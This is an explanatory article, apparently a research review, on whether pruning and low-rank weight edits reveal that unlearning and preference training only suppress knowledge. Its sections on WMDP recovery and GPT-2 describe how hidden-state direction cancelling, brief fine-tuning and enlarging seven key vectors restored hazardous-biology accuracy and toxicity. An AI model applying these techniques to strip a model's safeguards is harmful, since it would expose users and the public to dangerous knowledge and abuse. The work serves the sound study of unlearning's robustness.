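# Pruning and low-rank weight changes that restore unlearned or suppressed knowledge

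## What suppressed knowledge is and how changing weights can test for it

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, billions of them in a typical model. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word of its training text well. The weights come to hold much of what the text contained, including material a developer would rather not make public, such as a private person's address or methods for making a virus spread more easily. Machine unlearning tries to remove a chosen piece of knowledge from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Safety training has the more modest goal of teaching a model to decline certain requests, and the weights may well still hold the knowledge afterwards.

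Researchers can check whether a model still holds the knowledge by changing its weights a little further. They set a small number of weights to zero, or alter a weight matrix in a few directions, and then ask the original questions again. Neither method requires showing the model new text, so if the right answers return, the weights most likely held them all along.

Interest in unlearning began with privacy law. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, date it to around 2016, when experts began to treat unlearning as a way to honour the European "right to be forgotten". Safety later became another motive. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that users can get around refusals with jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat the refusal training), but a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge cannot reveal it even if a jailbreak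 succeeds. This argument holds only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge.

### Suppression and removal

Suppression keeps knowledge out of a model's output but leaves the weights that hold it usable. Removal changes the weights so that nobody can recover the knowledge from them. The two can look the same from the outside. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared treated copies of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion weights, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The scoring ignored refusals and took whichever answer letter the model rated most probable. The untreated model got 64.4% right, where blind guessing gives 25%. Two unlearning methods lowered the score to 29.9% and 29.5%. Ordinary refusal training on the same topics, which is not meant to remove knowledge, lowered it further, to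 27.9%.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) defines ideal unlearning using mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells you about another. After ideal unlearning, the mutual information between the weights and the unwanted data is close to zero, so someone with the whole model would learn almost nothing about the data from it. That quantity is hard to estimate for a network with billions of weights, and Łucki and colleagues use a practical test instead. For safety purposes, they count unlearning as a failure if there is even one way to get significant accuracy back without updating the weights, or by updating them with data that has little or nothing to do with the target. This test can show that knowledge was only suppressed, but it can't prove that knowledge was removed, however many recovery attempts fail.

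Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, to mean training a new model on data without the offending items. By their definition, nearly every change to a finished language model is suppression, and so is a filter that blocks certain outputs without changing the weights. Most researchers seem to accept that current methods tend to hide knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, write that methods relying on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically mask capabilities. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level of its scale, where the model merely stops giving the answers under ordinary prompting. But *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) says that the mechanism is still in dispute, and that its own two techniques may amount to "superficial masking".

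### Four training methods

Unlearning usually uses two collections of text, a forget set of what the model should lose and a retain set of what it should keep. Three of the methods below are for unlearning, and the last is a general preference-training technique that developers also use to teach refusals.

Ordinary training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient ascent reverses this by raising the loss on the forget set $S_F$. Gradient difference does the same while also lowering the loss on the retain set $S_R$, so it minimises $-L(S_F) + L(S_R)$.

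Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a repair to gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that plain ascent soon wrecks the whole model, because the loss has no upper limit and each step keeps pushing even on examples that the model has already lost. Their replacement is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

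where the fraction compares the probability of the unwanted answer $y$ to question $x$ under the current model with its probability under the original one, and $\beta$ is a constant. As that fraction shrinks, the push fades.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains some of a network's lower layers to output a fixed random vector on forget-set text instead of their usual hidden state (the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next). On retain-set text, it penalises any departure from the original hidden state. An early version by Li and colleagues, called CUT, steered hidden states from "expert" towards "novice" instead of towards a random vector.

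Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model. In the refusal training described above, Łucki and colleagues used refusals as the preferred answers and correct answers as the rejected ones.

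None of these objectives includes a term for whether the knowledge can still be recovered. They reward certain outputs or hidden states, and many settings of the weights would satisfy them. One such setting leaves the mechanism that produces the knowledge intact and adds a small component that overrides it. The objectives don't require this solution, but they don't discourage it either.

### Benchmarks and the model that never saw the data

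The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An early version had 4,157 questions; the public release has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The questions cover neighbours and precursors of hazardous knowledge, because publishing the most sensitive material would defeat the purpose. Researchers compare a model's WMDP score with its score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects used to measure general ability. When Li and colleagues applied the unlearning method CUT to Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity ones, while MMLU fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. They also tried to recover the lost answers from the model's hidden states with linear classifiers, but accuracy was barely above chance. They concluded that CUT does more than hide information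 superficially. Later work, such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), still uses WMDP with MMLU on the same Zephyr model.

The Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU) uses only invented knowledge. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 200, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes the benchmark as the de facto testbed for language models.

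The great advantage of Maini and colleagues' benchmark is that it takes little compute to train a reference model that never saw the forget set, and so shows what true absence of the knowledge looks like. No earlier text mentioned the benchmark's invented authors, so repeating the fine-tuning without the ones to be forgotten is enough. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues compute the probability the model gives to several wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one. They then run a statistical test on whether the distribution of this ratio differs between the unlearned model and the reference model. With 2 authors to forget, the test easily distinguished the unlearned model from the reference model for all four baseline methods, including gradient difference. With more authors to forget, the models that passed the test had become unusable for anything else.

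A model that never learned a set of facts can still score above zero on questions about them. Before Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on data about fictitious authors, its answers to questions about them had an overlap score of 0.36 with the correct answers (on a scale from 0 to 1), presumably because a question contains some of the wording of its answer. After fine-tuning, the score was 0.98. An unlearned model that scored 0 on these questions would therefore behave quite differently from a model that never saw the data.

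No such reference exists for WMDP. Building one would mean repeating the original training without the dangerous text, which Bogen and colleagues say is often prohibitively expensive for today's models. It would also be hard to decide which texts to leave out. They also point out that models generalise. A model can produce a phone number that was not in its training data because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Similarly, a model trained without the hazardous papers might beat the 25% guessing rate on WMDP from general biology alone. Researchers use that rate as a convenient stand-in for ignorance, but it is probably a little too low.

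With an accuracy before unlearning, one after it and one after some later intervention, it is possible to put the outcome in a single number, the recovery share:

$$\text{recovery share}=\frac{\text{accuracy after intervention}-\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after unlearning}}$$

A value of 0 means that none of the lost accuracy came back, and 1 means that all of it did. Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's biology accuracy from 29.9% to 64.7% by cancelling certain directions in its hidden states as it ran. The original model scored 64.4%, so they recovered 34.8 points against a loss of 34.5, a share of 101%. Briefly fine-tuning the NPO model raised its accuracy from 29.5% to 47.4%, a share of 51%.

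The recovery share is unstable when there was little for unlearning to remove. On the CUT figures above, a fluctuation of two percentage points moves the share by about 6 points for biology and 11 for cybersecurity. The share also doesn't measure lost utility, such as the drop in MMLU from 52.1% to 45.6% when the same team cancelled directions in the NPO model.

### Pruning, rank and low-rank change

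Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero, and was originally used to make networks smaller. It has an advantage over fine-tuning as a test for suppression, because an unlearned model fine-tuned on virology papers may learn virology again, whereas setting weights to zero gives it no virology to learn from. However, the choice of which weights to delete could itself carry information if someone searched long enough using the correct answers. Researchers often choose the weights using an importance score, which estimates how much a given behaviour depends on each one. Many papers call what they delete a "neuron", which can mean a single weight or a whole hidden unit (one of the intermediate values a layer computes) together with all the weights attached to it.

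The other kind of intervention treats a weight matrix as a whole. A matrix takes in one list of numbers and puts out another. The simplest kind responds to a single pattern in its input and writes a single pattern to its output, at some strength; such a matrix has rank one. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix $W$ into parts of this kind,

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0,$$

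where $v_i$ is the input pattern, $u_i$ the output pattern and $\sigma_i$ the strength. The patterns are at right angles to one another. The rank of $W$ is the number of parts with a strength above zero, in other words the number of independent directions in which the matrix does anything.

A low-rank change adds or removes only a few of these parts. It is small in a different sense from pruning, because it can alter every entry in a matrix but takes relatively few numbers to specify. Two lists of 4,096 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries. Much fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a low-rank addition and leaves the original matrix unchanged. Łucki and colleagues used LoRA for their fine-tuning runs. For any kind of training, the weight difference, $\Delta W$, is the weights after training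 minus the weights before, and its rank can be measured.

A case small enough to check by hand:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\3&3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the block of threes is the original matrix and unlearning added the matrix on the far right. Setting entries of the left-hand side to zero cannot turn it back into threes. But its SVD has two parts, of strength 6 and 2, and dropping the weaker one recovers the threes exactly. I chose the numbers so that the original and the edit are orthogonal. In a real network they will usually overlap, and the SVD of the finished matrix will mix them, so one would want $\Delta W$ itself.

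### A toy model in three versions

A hypothetical model answers one four-choice question. The three wrong options each have a score of 0, and one hidden unit adds 5 to the score of the right option. Language models turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the right option gets $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or 98%. This example compares three ways to "unlearn" the answer.

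In the inhibitor version, training leaves the first unit unchanged and adds a new unit that contributes −6. The right option's score is now 5 − 6 = −1, and its probability is 11%. Deleting the new unit returns the score to +5.

In the erased version, training sets the first unit's weight to 0, so all four options tie at 25%. Deletion can only remove contributions, and the only one that supported the correct answer is already gone, so no deletion can restore the answer.

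The flipped version has a single weight throughout, which training moves from 5 to −1. The output is 11%, the same as in the inhibitor version, so questioning cannot distinguish the two models, but pruning can. Setting the weight to 0 only raises the right option to 25%, which is chance. Only undoing the weight difference of −6 restores the weight to 5.

| Version | Probability of right answer after unlearning | After the best deletion | Recovery share |
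|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibitor | 11% | 98% | 100% |
| Erased | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Flipped | 11% | 25% | 16% |

The 16% in the last row is spurious. The formula treats the probability as an accuracy, so it counts the deletion as a partial recovery, although the deletion only raised the model from worse than guessing to guessing. With a weight of −1, the knowledge was suppressed but still present, because picking the lowest-scoring option gave the right answer. Pruning the weight to 0 destroyed that information.

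Undoing the whole weight difference is a weak test on its own, because it restores the original model whether the knowledge was suppressed or erased. It also requires the original weights, and anyone who has those already has the knowledge. The test is more informative when undoing a small part of the difference is enough to restore the knowledge, or when someone can estimate the difference without the original weights.

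Pruning, then, reveals suppression only where the suppression and the knowledge sit in different weights. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, measured something close to this in real but tiny networks. The networks compress 16 input features into 4 hidden numbers and then reconstruct the features, and the researchers trained them to stop reporting one feature. In the basic set-up, the encoder, which produces the hidden numbers, stayed fixed during this training. Restoring a single bias (a constant added to that feature's output score) to its earlier value then raised detection from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the bias had been acting as the inhibitor. When the encoder could also change during suppression, the same repair reached only 0.501, although a more flexible classifier could still detect the feature from the hidden numbers,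 at 0.722.

They also tried to repair the silent output by taking the absolute value of its score. The output grew, but it grew most on inputs that lacked the feature, and detection was 0.159. The equivalent mistake with a language model would be to count new text about viruses as recovery without checking whether it is correct. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics.

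If deleting a few weights restores correct answers, that is good evidence that the model still had the knowledge and that something separate was suppressing it. If no correct answers return, the knowledge may be gone, or training may have put the suppression in the same weights that store the knowledge. Pruning alone can't distinguish these two possibilities.

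## Small synthetic transformers: pruning away what fine-tuning added

Pruning results on ordinary language models are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what the models could do before fine-tuning, or how they did it. A restored answer might come from the old mechanism or from a different one that happens to work. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building small transformers whose abilities they had chosen themselves. These models do little except count letters and find positions in strings. The researchers asked whether fine-tuning deletes an old ability or leaves it in place and changes what the model does with it.

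### Building a model with a known ability

In the first set-up, Jain and colleagues used Tracr, a software library that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, without training. They built a three-block transformer that counts how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead.

In the second set-up, the model learns the ability, as real models do. Jain and colleagues trained a six-block model with about three million weights on five counting and indexing tasks. The training strings come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules, each with a probability, for growing a string from a start symbol. Each example begins with markers that indicate the task, such as counting *a* in the last 40 positions. In one version, 99.9% of the examples in each letter-based task concerned *a* and 0.1% concerned *b*. That model counted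 *a* with 100% accuracy and *b* with 27%. In another version, the split was 50% *a*, 30% *b* and 20% *c*, and the model was almost perfect on both *a* and *b*. They then fine-tuned the model on counting *b* for 10,000 steps.

They also planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data by giving a chosen share of the strings exactly one more *b* than *a*s. If every string has this pattern, a model can always answer correctly by counting *a*s and adding one. Strings without the pattern show whether a model is using the shortcut. Given 12 *a*s and 9 *b*s, a model using it would answer 13 instead of 9.

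By the paper's definition, a model has a capability if a simple linear readout at some layer gives the right result, whether or not the model outputs it. In this example, the old capability $f$ is counting *a*, and $g$ is a change applied to its result, here $g(n)=n+1$. The old capability is strongly relevant to the new task if $g(f(x))$ is correct throughout that task, and weakly relevant if it is correct only on the fine-tuning examples, as with the shortcut. Jain and colleagues controlled relevance through the original training data, since a model trained on many examples of counting *b* can do so without a shortcut based on *a*.

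They called $g$ a wrapper when they could trace it to particular components, often in the later half of the network. Revival means the model does the old task well again after someone removes the wrapper or trains the model to forget it.

### What pruning brought back

To choose what to delete, Jain and colleagues computed a score for each weight $w$,

$$w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ is the loss on the old task of counting *a*. Setting $w$ to zero changes it by $-w$, so to a first approximation the loss falls by exactly this amount. The weights with the highest scores are therefore the ones that most obstruct the old ability. They deleted the top scorers in a single step, with no training afterwards.

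Fine-tuning the Tracr model on strings that all had the pattern lowered its accuracy on *a* to about 10% or less at the learning rates where a wrapper formed. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.) Deleting a single weight then raised accuracy by over 60%, which must mean percentage points given the low start, so the recovery share was above 0.6. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so it had not merely settled on one common count.

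Pruning the grammar models meant deleting "neurons", the paper's term for whole rows of a weight matrix. When the original training had rarely involved *b* and the fine-tuning used a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 rows was enough for the model to count *a* well again, and its accuracy on *b* fell correspondingly. A model of this size in the standard layout has roughly 10,000 rows, so the deleted rows were at most about 0.15% of the total.

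The search used the correct answers to the old task, but it is unlikely to have taught the network the task again. Specifying 15 rows out of 10,000 takes about 160 bits, which is very little information for teaching a network to count. The same search, with the same answers, also found nothing to remove in some of the other models.

### When revival failed

The table shows results for the grammar model trained with *b* in only 0.1% of its counting examples, after fine-tuning at the lowest and highest learning rates. Accuracy on *a* is measured on strings without the pattern.

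| Learning rate | Fine-tuning strings with the pattern | Accuracy on *a* | Accuracy on *b*, pattern absent | Accuracy on *b*, pattern present | Pruning revealed a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | all | 2.3% | 0% | 99.9% | yes |
| 0.000001 | none | 29% | 51.8% | 29.2% | yes |
| 0.0001 | all | 15.2% | 1.6% | 100% | yes |
| 0.0001 | none | 9.5% | 100% | 87.5% | no |

The first row is the clearest case of a wrapper, because the model gets *b* right whenever the shortcut works and never when it doesn't. In the last row, the model has learned to count *b*, and pruning revealed no separate component to delete. At the middle learning rate, 0.00001, a wrapper also formed when only some of the strings had the pattern.

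This makes sense if training takes the easiest route. Small steps can't build a new counting mechanism in the time allowed, so training adapts the existing one. Large steps can build a new one, but only if the data requires it, which it doesn't when a shortcut works on every training example.

Strong relevance changed the outcome. The model with the 50/30/20 split still scored 97.6% on *a* after fine-tuning at the lowest rate, even when every string had the pattern, leaving almost nothing to revive. At the highest rate and without the pattern, its accuracy on *a* fell to 14.7%, and pruning only partly restored the ability. Jain and colleagues call the component responsible an inhibitor, a wrapper that blocks the old ability, and they found it mainly in the models with the longest original training. Of their cases, this one most resembles suppression after unlearning, so the incomplete revival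 matters.

What counts as a small learning rate also depends on the task. In a second Tracr model, compiled to find the fifth-largest letter in a string, three of the four rates damaged the sorting step that everything else depended on. The lowest rate left that step intact and changed only the final one, which picks a letter from the sorted list.

### Evidence that pruning can miss

Jain and colleagues looked for the old ability in two other ways. In one, they trained a linear classifier, known as a probe, to predict the count of *a* from the hidden state after each block. The probes usually did about as well on the fine-tuned model as on the original, but they did worse where the old ability was only weakly relevant and the learning rate was higher.

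The other was reverse fine-tuning, in which they trained the model on the old task again and measured how quickly it improved. For comparison, they took a model that had only ever learned to count *b* and taught it to count *a*, which took about 4,500 steps. Models with a strongly relevant ability recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps, which is hard to explain unless much of the mechanism had survived. Models with a weakly relevant ability took about 3,000 steps, faster than the comparison model but not dramatically so. Pruning gave its most striking results in this same weakly relevant condition.

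Reverse fine-tuning also worked on grammar models fine-tuned at the highest rate, including those trained without the pattern, where pruning had found no wrapper. But after the Tracr model was fine-tuned at the largest rate used for it, retraining in small steps did not bring the old count back, and Jain and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning had damaged the ability itself.

Most of this fine-tuning taught a new task without trying to remove the old one. In a test closer to unlearning, some models were trained to give the number of *b*s when asked for the number of *a*s. Reverse fine-tuning restored the correct answer about as quickly as before, and probes could usually still read the count of *a*. The paper doesn't report pruning for these models, so it has no direct test of pruning after deliberate removal.

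A further experiment shows that suppression can be narrow. During the original training, the model learned three markers that all meant "count", and fine-tuning used only one of them. Afterwards, the model failed to count *a* when that marker introduced the request. But if *b* had been common enough in the original training, the model counted *a* perfectly with either of the other two markers.

### TinyStories

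The most realistic models in the paper have 91 million weights and write short children's stories in English. They were trained on TinyStories, a collection of stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and labeled for features such as plot twists. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the models not to write twists, then trained them again on stories with twists. As a control, they used a model whose original training data contained no twists.

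The harshest fine-tuning method removed all stories with twists and paired the instruction to write a twist with stories that had none. It lowered the share of generated stories with a twist to 12%, equal to the control. After 30 steps of retraining the share was 56%, against 31% for the control. By 3,000 steps it was 75% against 81%, so any advantage was in speed. Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, the gap at 30 steps is four stories. In the loss measurements, which are better evidence, the fine-tuned models improved within 30 to 300 steps and reached a level that the control never did. Probes also found that the hidden states had lost very little information about twists. But Jain and colleagues did not report pruning any of these models, so their evidence that a few neurons can hold a wrapper comes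 entirely from counting and similar tasks.

### What carries over to large models

The general method carries over to larger models, and researchers have since pruned a seven-billion-weight model after unlearning. The figure of 5 to 15 neurons lacks similar support. It comes from a three-million-weight network in which the simplest way to do the new task was to add one to an old answer.

Some evidence from larger models suggests that safety training makes a small and separable change. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained grammar-based models to decline unsafe requests, using supervised training, DPO and a form of unlearning. In the later layers, the output directions of the weight difference $\Delta W$ were nearly orthogonal to those the original matrix could produce, much more so than after ordinary instruction training. $\Delta W$ acted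 through a few directions, strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones. They repeated the comparison of output directions on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B and report that several of their claims transfer. But for Llama they compared the base model with the finished chat model, so $\Delta W$ includes everything else that chat training taught. The change they describe is also low-rank, but it may still involve many neurons.

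Counting uses a single procedure for every string, so one small change can spoil every answer, but it is less obvious how a small change could hide thousands of unrelated facts. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose one mechanism in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a transformer on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it only on new ones. When the new answers came from a limited part of the vocabulary, recall collapsed for old facts whose answers lay outside that part. It then partly recovered, although the old facts never reappeared in training, and finally declined slowly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) had already introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for performance losses in which the knowledge survives.

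Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a minimal model in which each fact has a key, a list of numbers that represents its subject:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

All keys share the part $\mu$, while $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much they have in common. A training step on one fact moves the hidden states of all facts with similar keys. Since the specific parts are nearly at right angles to one another, their effects largely cancel, and the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact moves approximately as

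$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta_B,$$

where $\bar\delta_B$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Every old fact therefore shifts in the same direction at the same speed. The shift favours the new answers over the old ones, but the differences between the old facts survive. Removing only the part of the first layer's weight change that acts on $\mu$, a rank-one correction, restored recall of the old facts almost completely when it was at its lowest.

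The result extends from the minimal model to a pretrained language model. Removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts, with better recall than the fine-tuned model at the same accuracy on the new facts. Pruning a few neurons would probably miss such a low-rank change. The slow decline that followed came instead from changes specific to individual facts. These built up as training continued, and correcting the shared shift helped less and less.

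## Toxicity in GPT-2: reactivating seven vectors after preference training

Jain and colleagues' synthetic experiments involved counting letters, which a developer would have little reason to suppress. Two months after those experiments were published, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, asked a similar question about abusive language in GPT-2 medium, an English model with 355 million weights. They trained it with DPO, which other researchers have also used to suppress hazardous knowledge. DPO made the model much less abusive by changing a huge number of weights very slightly, and enlarging seven vectors brought the abuse back. Later work confirmed on larger models that the weight changes are tiny, but a paper Lee co-wrote corrected the explanation of how those changes reduce toxicity.

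### Keys, values and a toxic direction

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running hidden state. In GPT-2 medium, 24 of these additions come from feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately. A feed-forward layer has 4,096 hidden units, and each unit has two lists of 1,024 numbers: a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. For a hidden state $x$, the layer adds

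$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(x\cdot k_i).$$

The product $x\cdot k_i$ is large when the input matches the key. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers close to zero. The output is therefore a sum of value vectors, each weighted by how well the input matches its key. In this line of work, a "neuron" is a key together with its value.

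A value vector raises the probability of some words relative to others. Adding $m_i v_i$ to the hidden state multiplies the unnormalised probability of a word $w$ by $\exp(e_w\cdot m_i v_i)$, where $e_w$ is the vector that represents $w$. A value vector that promotes a word when $m_i$ is positive therefore suppresses it when $m_i$ is negative.

To find the value vectors that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's last hidden states, using 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The probe correctly classified 94% of the held-out comments. Because the probe is a direction in hidden-state space, they could rank all 98,304 value vectors by cosine similarity to it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), and they kept the top 128. One of these promoted words like "delusional" and "arrogant", another promoted "shameful" and "coward", and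 several promoted obscenities.

Subtracting these vectors also made the model's text less toxic. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated service that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The unmodified model's average score was 0.453. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the last hidden state lowered it to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245.

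### A small change in every weight

For the DPO training, Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, each pair with one ordinary and one toxic continuation. They produced the toxic ones by steering GPT-2 with the same probe, so the training targeted roughly the kind of toxicity that the probe detects. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208.

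Yet every parameter Lee and colleagues compared, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. This similarity is limited evidence that the toxic vectors survived, because the weights of the whole model had stayed equally close to their old values while its behaviour changed a great deal. Lee and colleagues had to activate the toxic vectors to show that they still worked.

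On the same prompts, the toxic vectors had lower weights $m_i$ after DPO, although their keys were practically the same, so the hidden states reaching them must have moved. Lee and colleagues call this movement an offset and traced it to value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors had shifted in the direction opposite to the offset, but they still contributed to it because most units are inactive on any given input, and $\sigma$ gives inactive units a slightly negative weight. The negative weight reverses the shift, so each of these units pushes the hidden state slightly in the direction of the offset. Thousands of these pushes add up, and the hidden state matches the toxic keys less closely.

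This differs from the localised wrappers in Jain and colleagues' counting models. Lee and colleagues suspect the difference comes from DPO's objective, which holds the model close to a reference copy and so discourages large changes to any one weight. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A short training run with small steps would also keep the changes small.

### Enlarging seven keys

In the confirming test, Lee and colleagues took the seven value vectors most similar to the probe and made their keys several times longer. They changed nothing else and did no further training.

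| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.453 | 21.70 | 0.193 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |
| After DPO, seven keys enlarged | 0.458 | 23.30 | 0.195 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better), and F1 measures how much its continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlap with the real ones. The recovery share is 102% when calculated from toxicity scores instead of accuracies. Perplexity stayed at its post-DPO level instead of returning to 21.70. We would expect this if the offset was still in place and the enlarged keys were overpowering it.

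The seven keys contain 7,168 numbers, about 0.002% of the model's weights, whereas DPO had spread its change over nearly all the model's weights. Changing so few weights could undo DPO's effect because they belonged to the toxic mechanism, while the offset that suppressed it was elsewhere. Pruning a few weights would probably have achieved little, since no small group of weights produced the offset.

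Enlarging is thus a different test from pruning. In the inhibitor version of the toy model, tripling the old unit's contribution raises the right answer's score from 5 − 6 = −1 to 15 − 6 = 9, which lifts its probability above 99.9%. The result is the same if the inhibitor is a thousand small units that together subtract 6. In the erased version, the old unit contributes zero, so tripling its contribution changes nothing.

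Under the formula above, lengthening a key amplifies $x\cdot k$ but never changes its sign. It therefore can't enlarge the region of hidden states that activates the key's value vector, although Lee and colleagues describe it that way. Suppose that $x\cdot k$ was 2 before DPO and the offset reduced it to 0.4. A key five times as long restores it to 2. If the offset had reduced it to −0.4, the longer key would give −2 and the unit would stay off. (GPT-2's layers also add a constant to $x\cdot k$, which the formula omits, so in the real network a longer key can switch some units back on.) Most likely, DPO had reduced $x\cdot k$ on many inputs without making it negative.

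The comparison also lacks a control in which the same seven keys are enlarged in the original GPT-2. That model's toxicity may well have risen too. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) amplified the toxic vectors of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model that had not been detoxified, and its toxicity climbed quickly. Some of the toxicity in Lee and colleagues' test may therefore be new, and the close match between 0.458 and 0.453 may partly reflect how far they enlarged the keys. Even so, the test shows that DPO did not erase the toxic vectors, because they could still drive the output afterward.

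### How much a few toxic neurons explain

*Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024) tested whether DPO works by steering hidden states away from the toxic keys. If it does, lowering the toxic neurons' activations directly should have much the same effect. The paper used activation patching to set the 128 most toxic neurons in the original GPT-2 medium to their post-DPO activation levels. This reduced the toxicity score only from 0.453 to 0.404, 20% of the reduction DPO achieved. Switching the neurons off did no better, giving a score of 0.409.

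They also added up how much less each neuron contributed along the probe direction after DPO. The toxic neurons whose activations had fallen accounted for 4.9% of the total reduction. This figure is lower than the 20% partly because it counts only each neuron's direct contribution, while patching also captures the effects on later layers.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) is the full version, with Lee as a co-author, and covers four models. It uses a different toxicity classifier, so its GPT-2 scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. The third column gives the share of DPO's toxicity reduction that came from patching the 256 most toxic neurons.

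| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Share from 256 toxic neurons | Toxicity after patching all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

GPT-2, the model on which Lee and colleagues based their account, turns out to be the one where it works best.

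The "four groups" in the last column contain every neuron that pushed less towards toxicity after DPO, a little over half of all neurons. Yang and colleagues grouped these neurons by whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity, and by whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Activations fell in the neurons whose vectors point towards toxicity and rose in those whose vectors point away from it. Lee and colleagues had considered only the neurons that point towards toxicity and had positive activations before DPO.

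Patching all four groups roughly matched DPO or beat it, but this is less impressive because the selection leaves out the nearly half of neurons that DPO had moved the wrong way. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Yang and colleagues used no activations from the DPO model and instead shifted 55% of the neurons in each group by 1% in whichever direction reduced toxicity. These small changes to many neurons lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.203 and Llama's to 0.241, about the same as with DPO, although the F1 scores dropped somewhat.

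Duan and colleagues found the same limit when they deleted the 500 most toxic vectors. Toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in the small Qwen3 model. They attribute this to the remaining vectors, which can combine to produce toxic words. A vector that looks harmless can promote obscenities when its activation is negative, and Yang and colleagues report that about 87% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have negative activations.

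These results don't contradict the test with seven keys. Amplifying a few vectors far beyond their usual level can be enough to produce toxic text, even if none of them is normally necessary for it. But the test can't show that DPO worked by making those vectors less active, and the patching results show that this was a minor part of DPO's effect.

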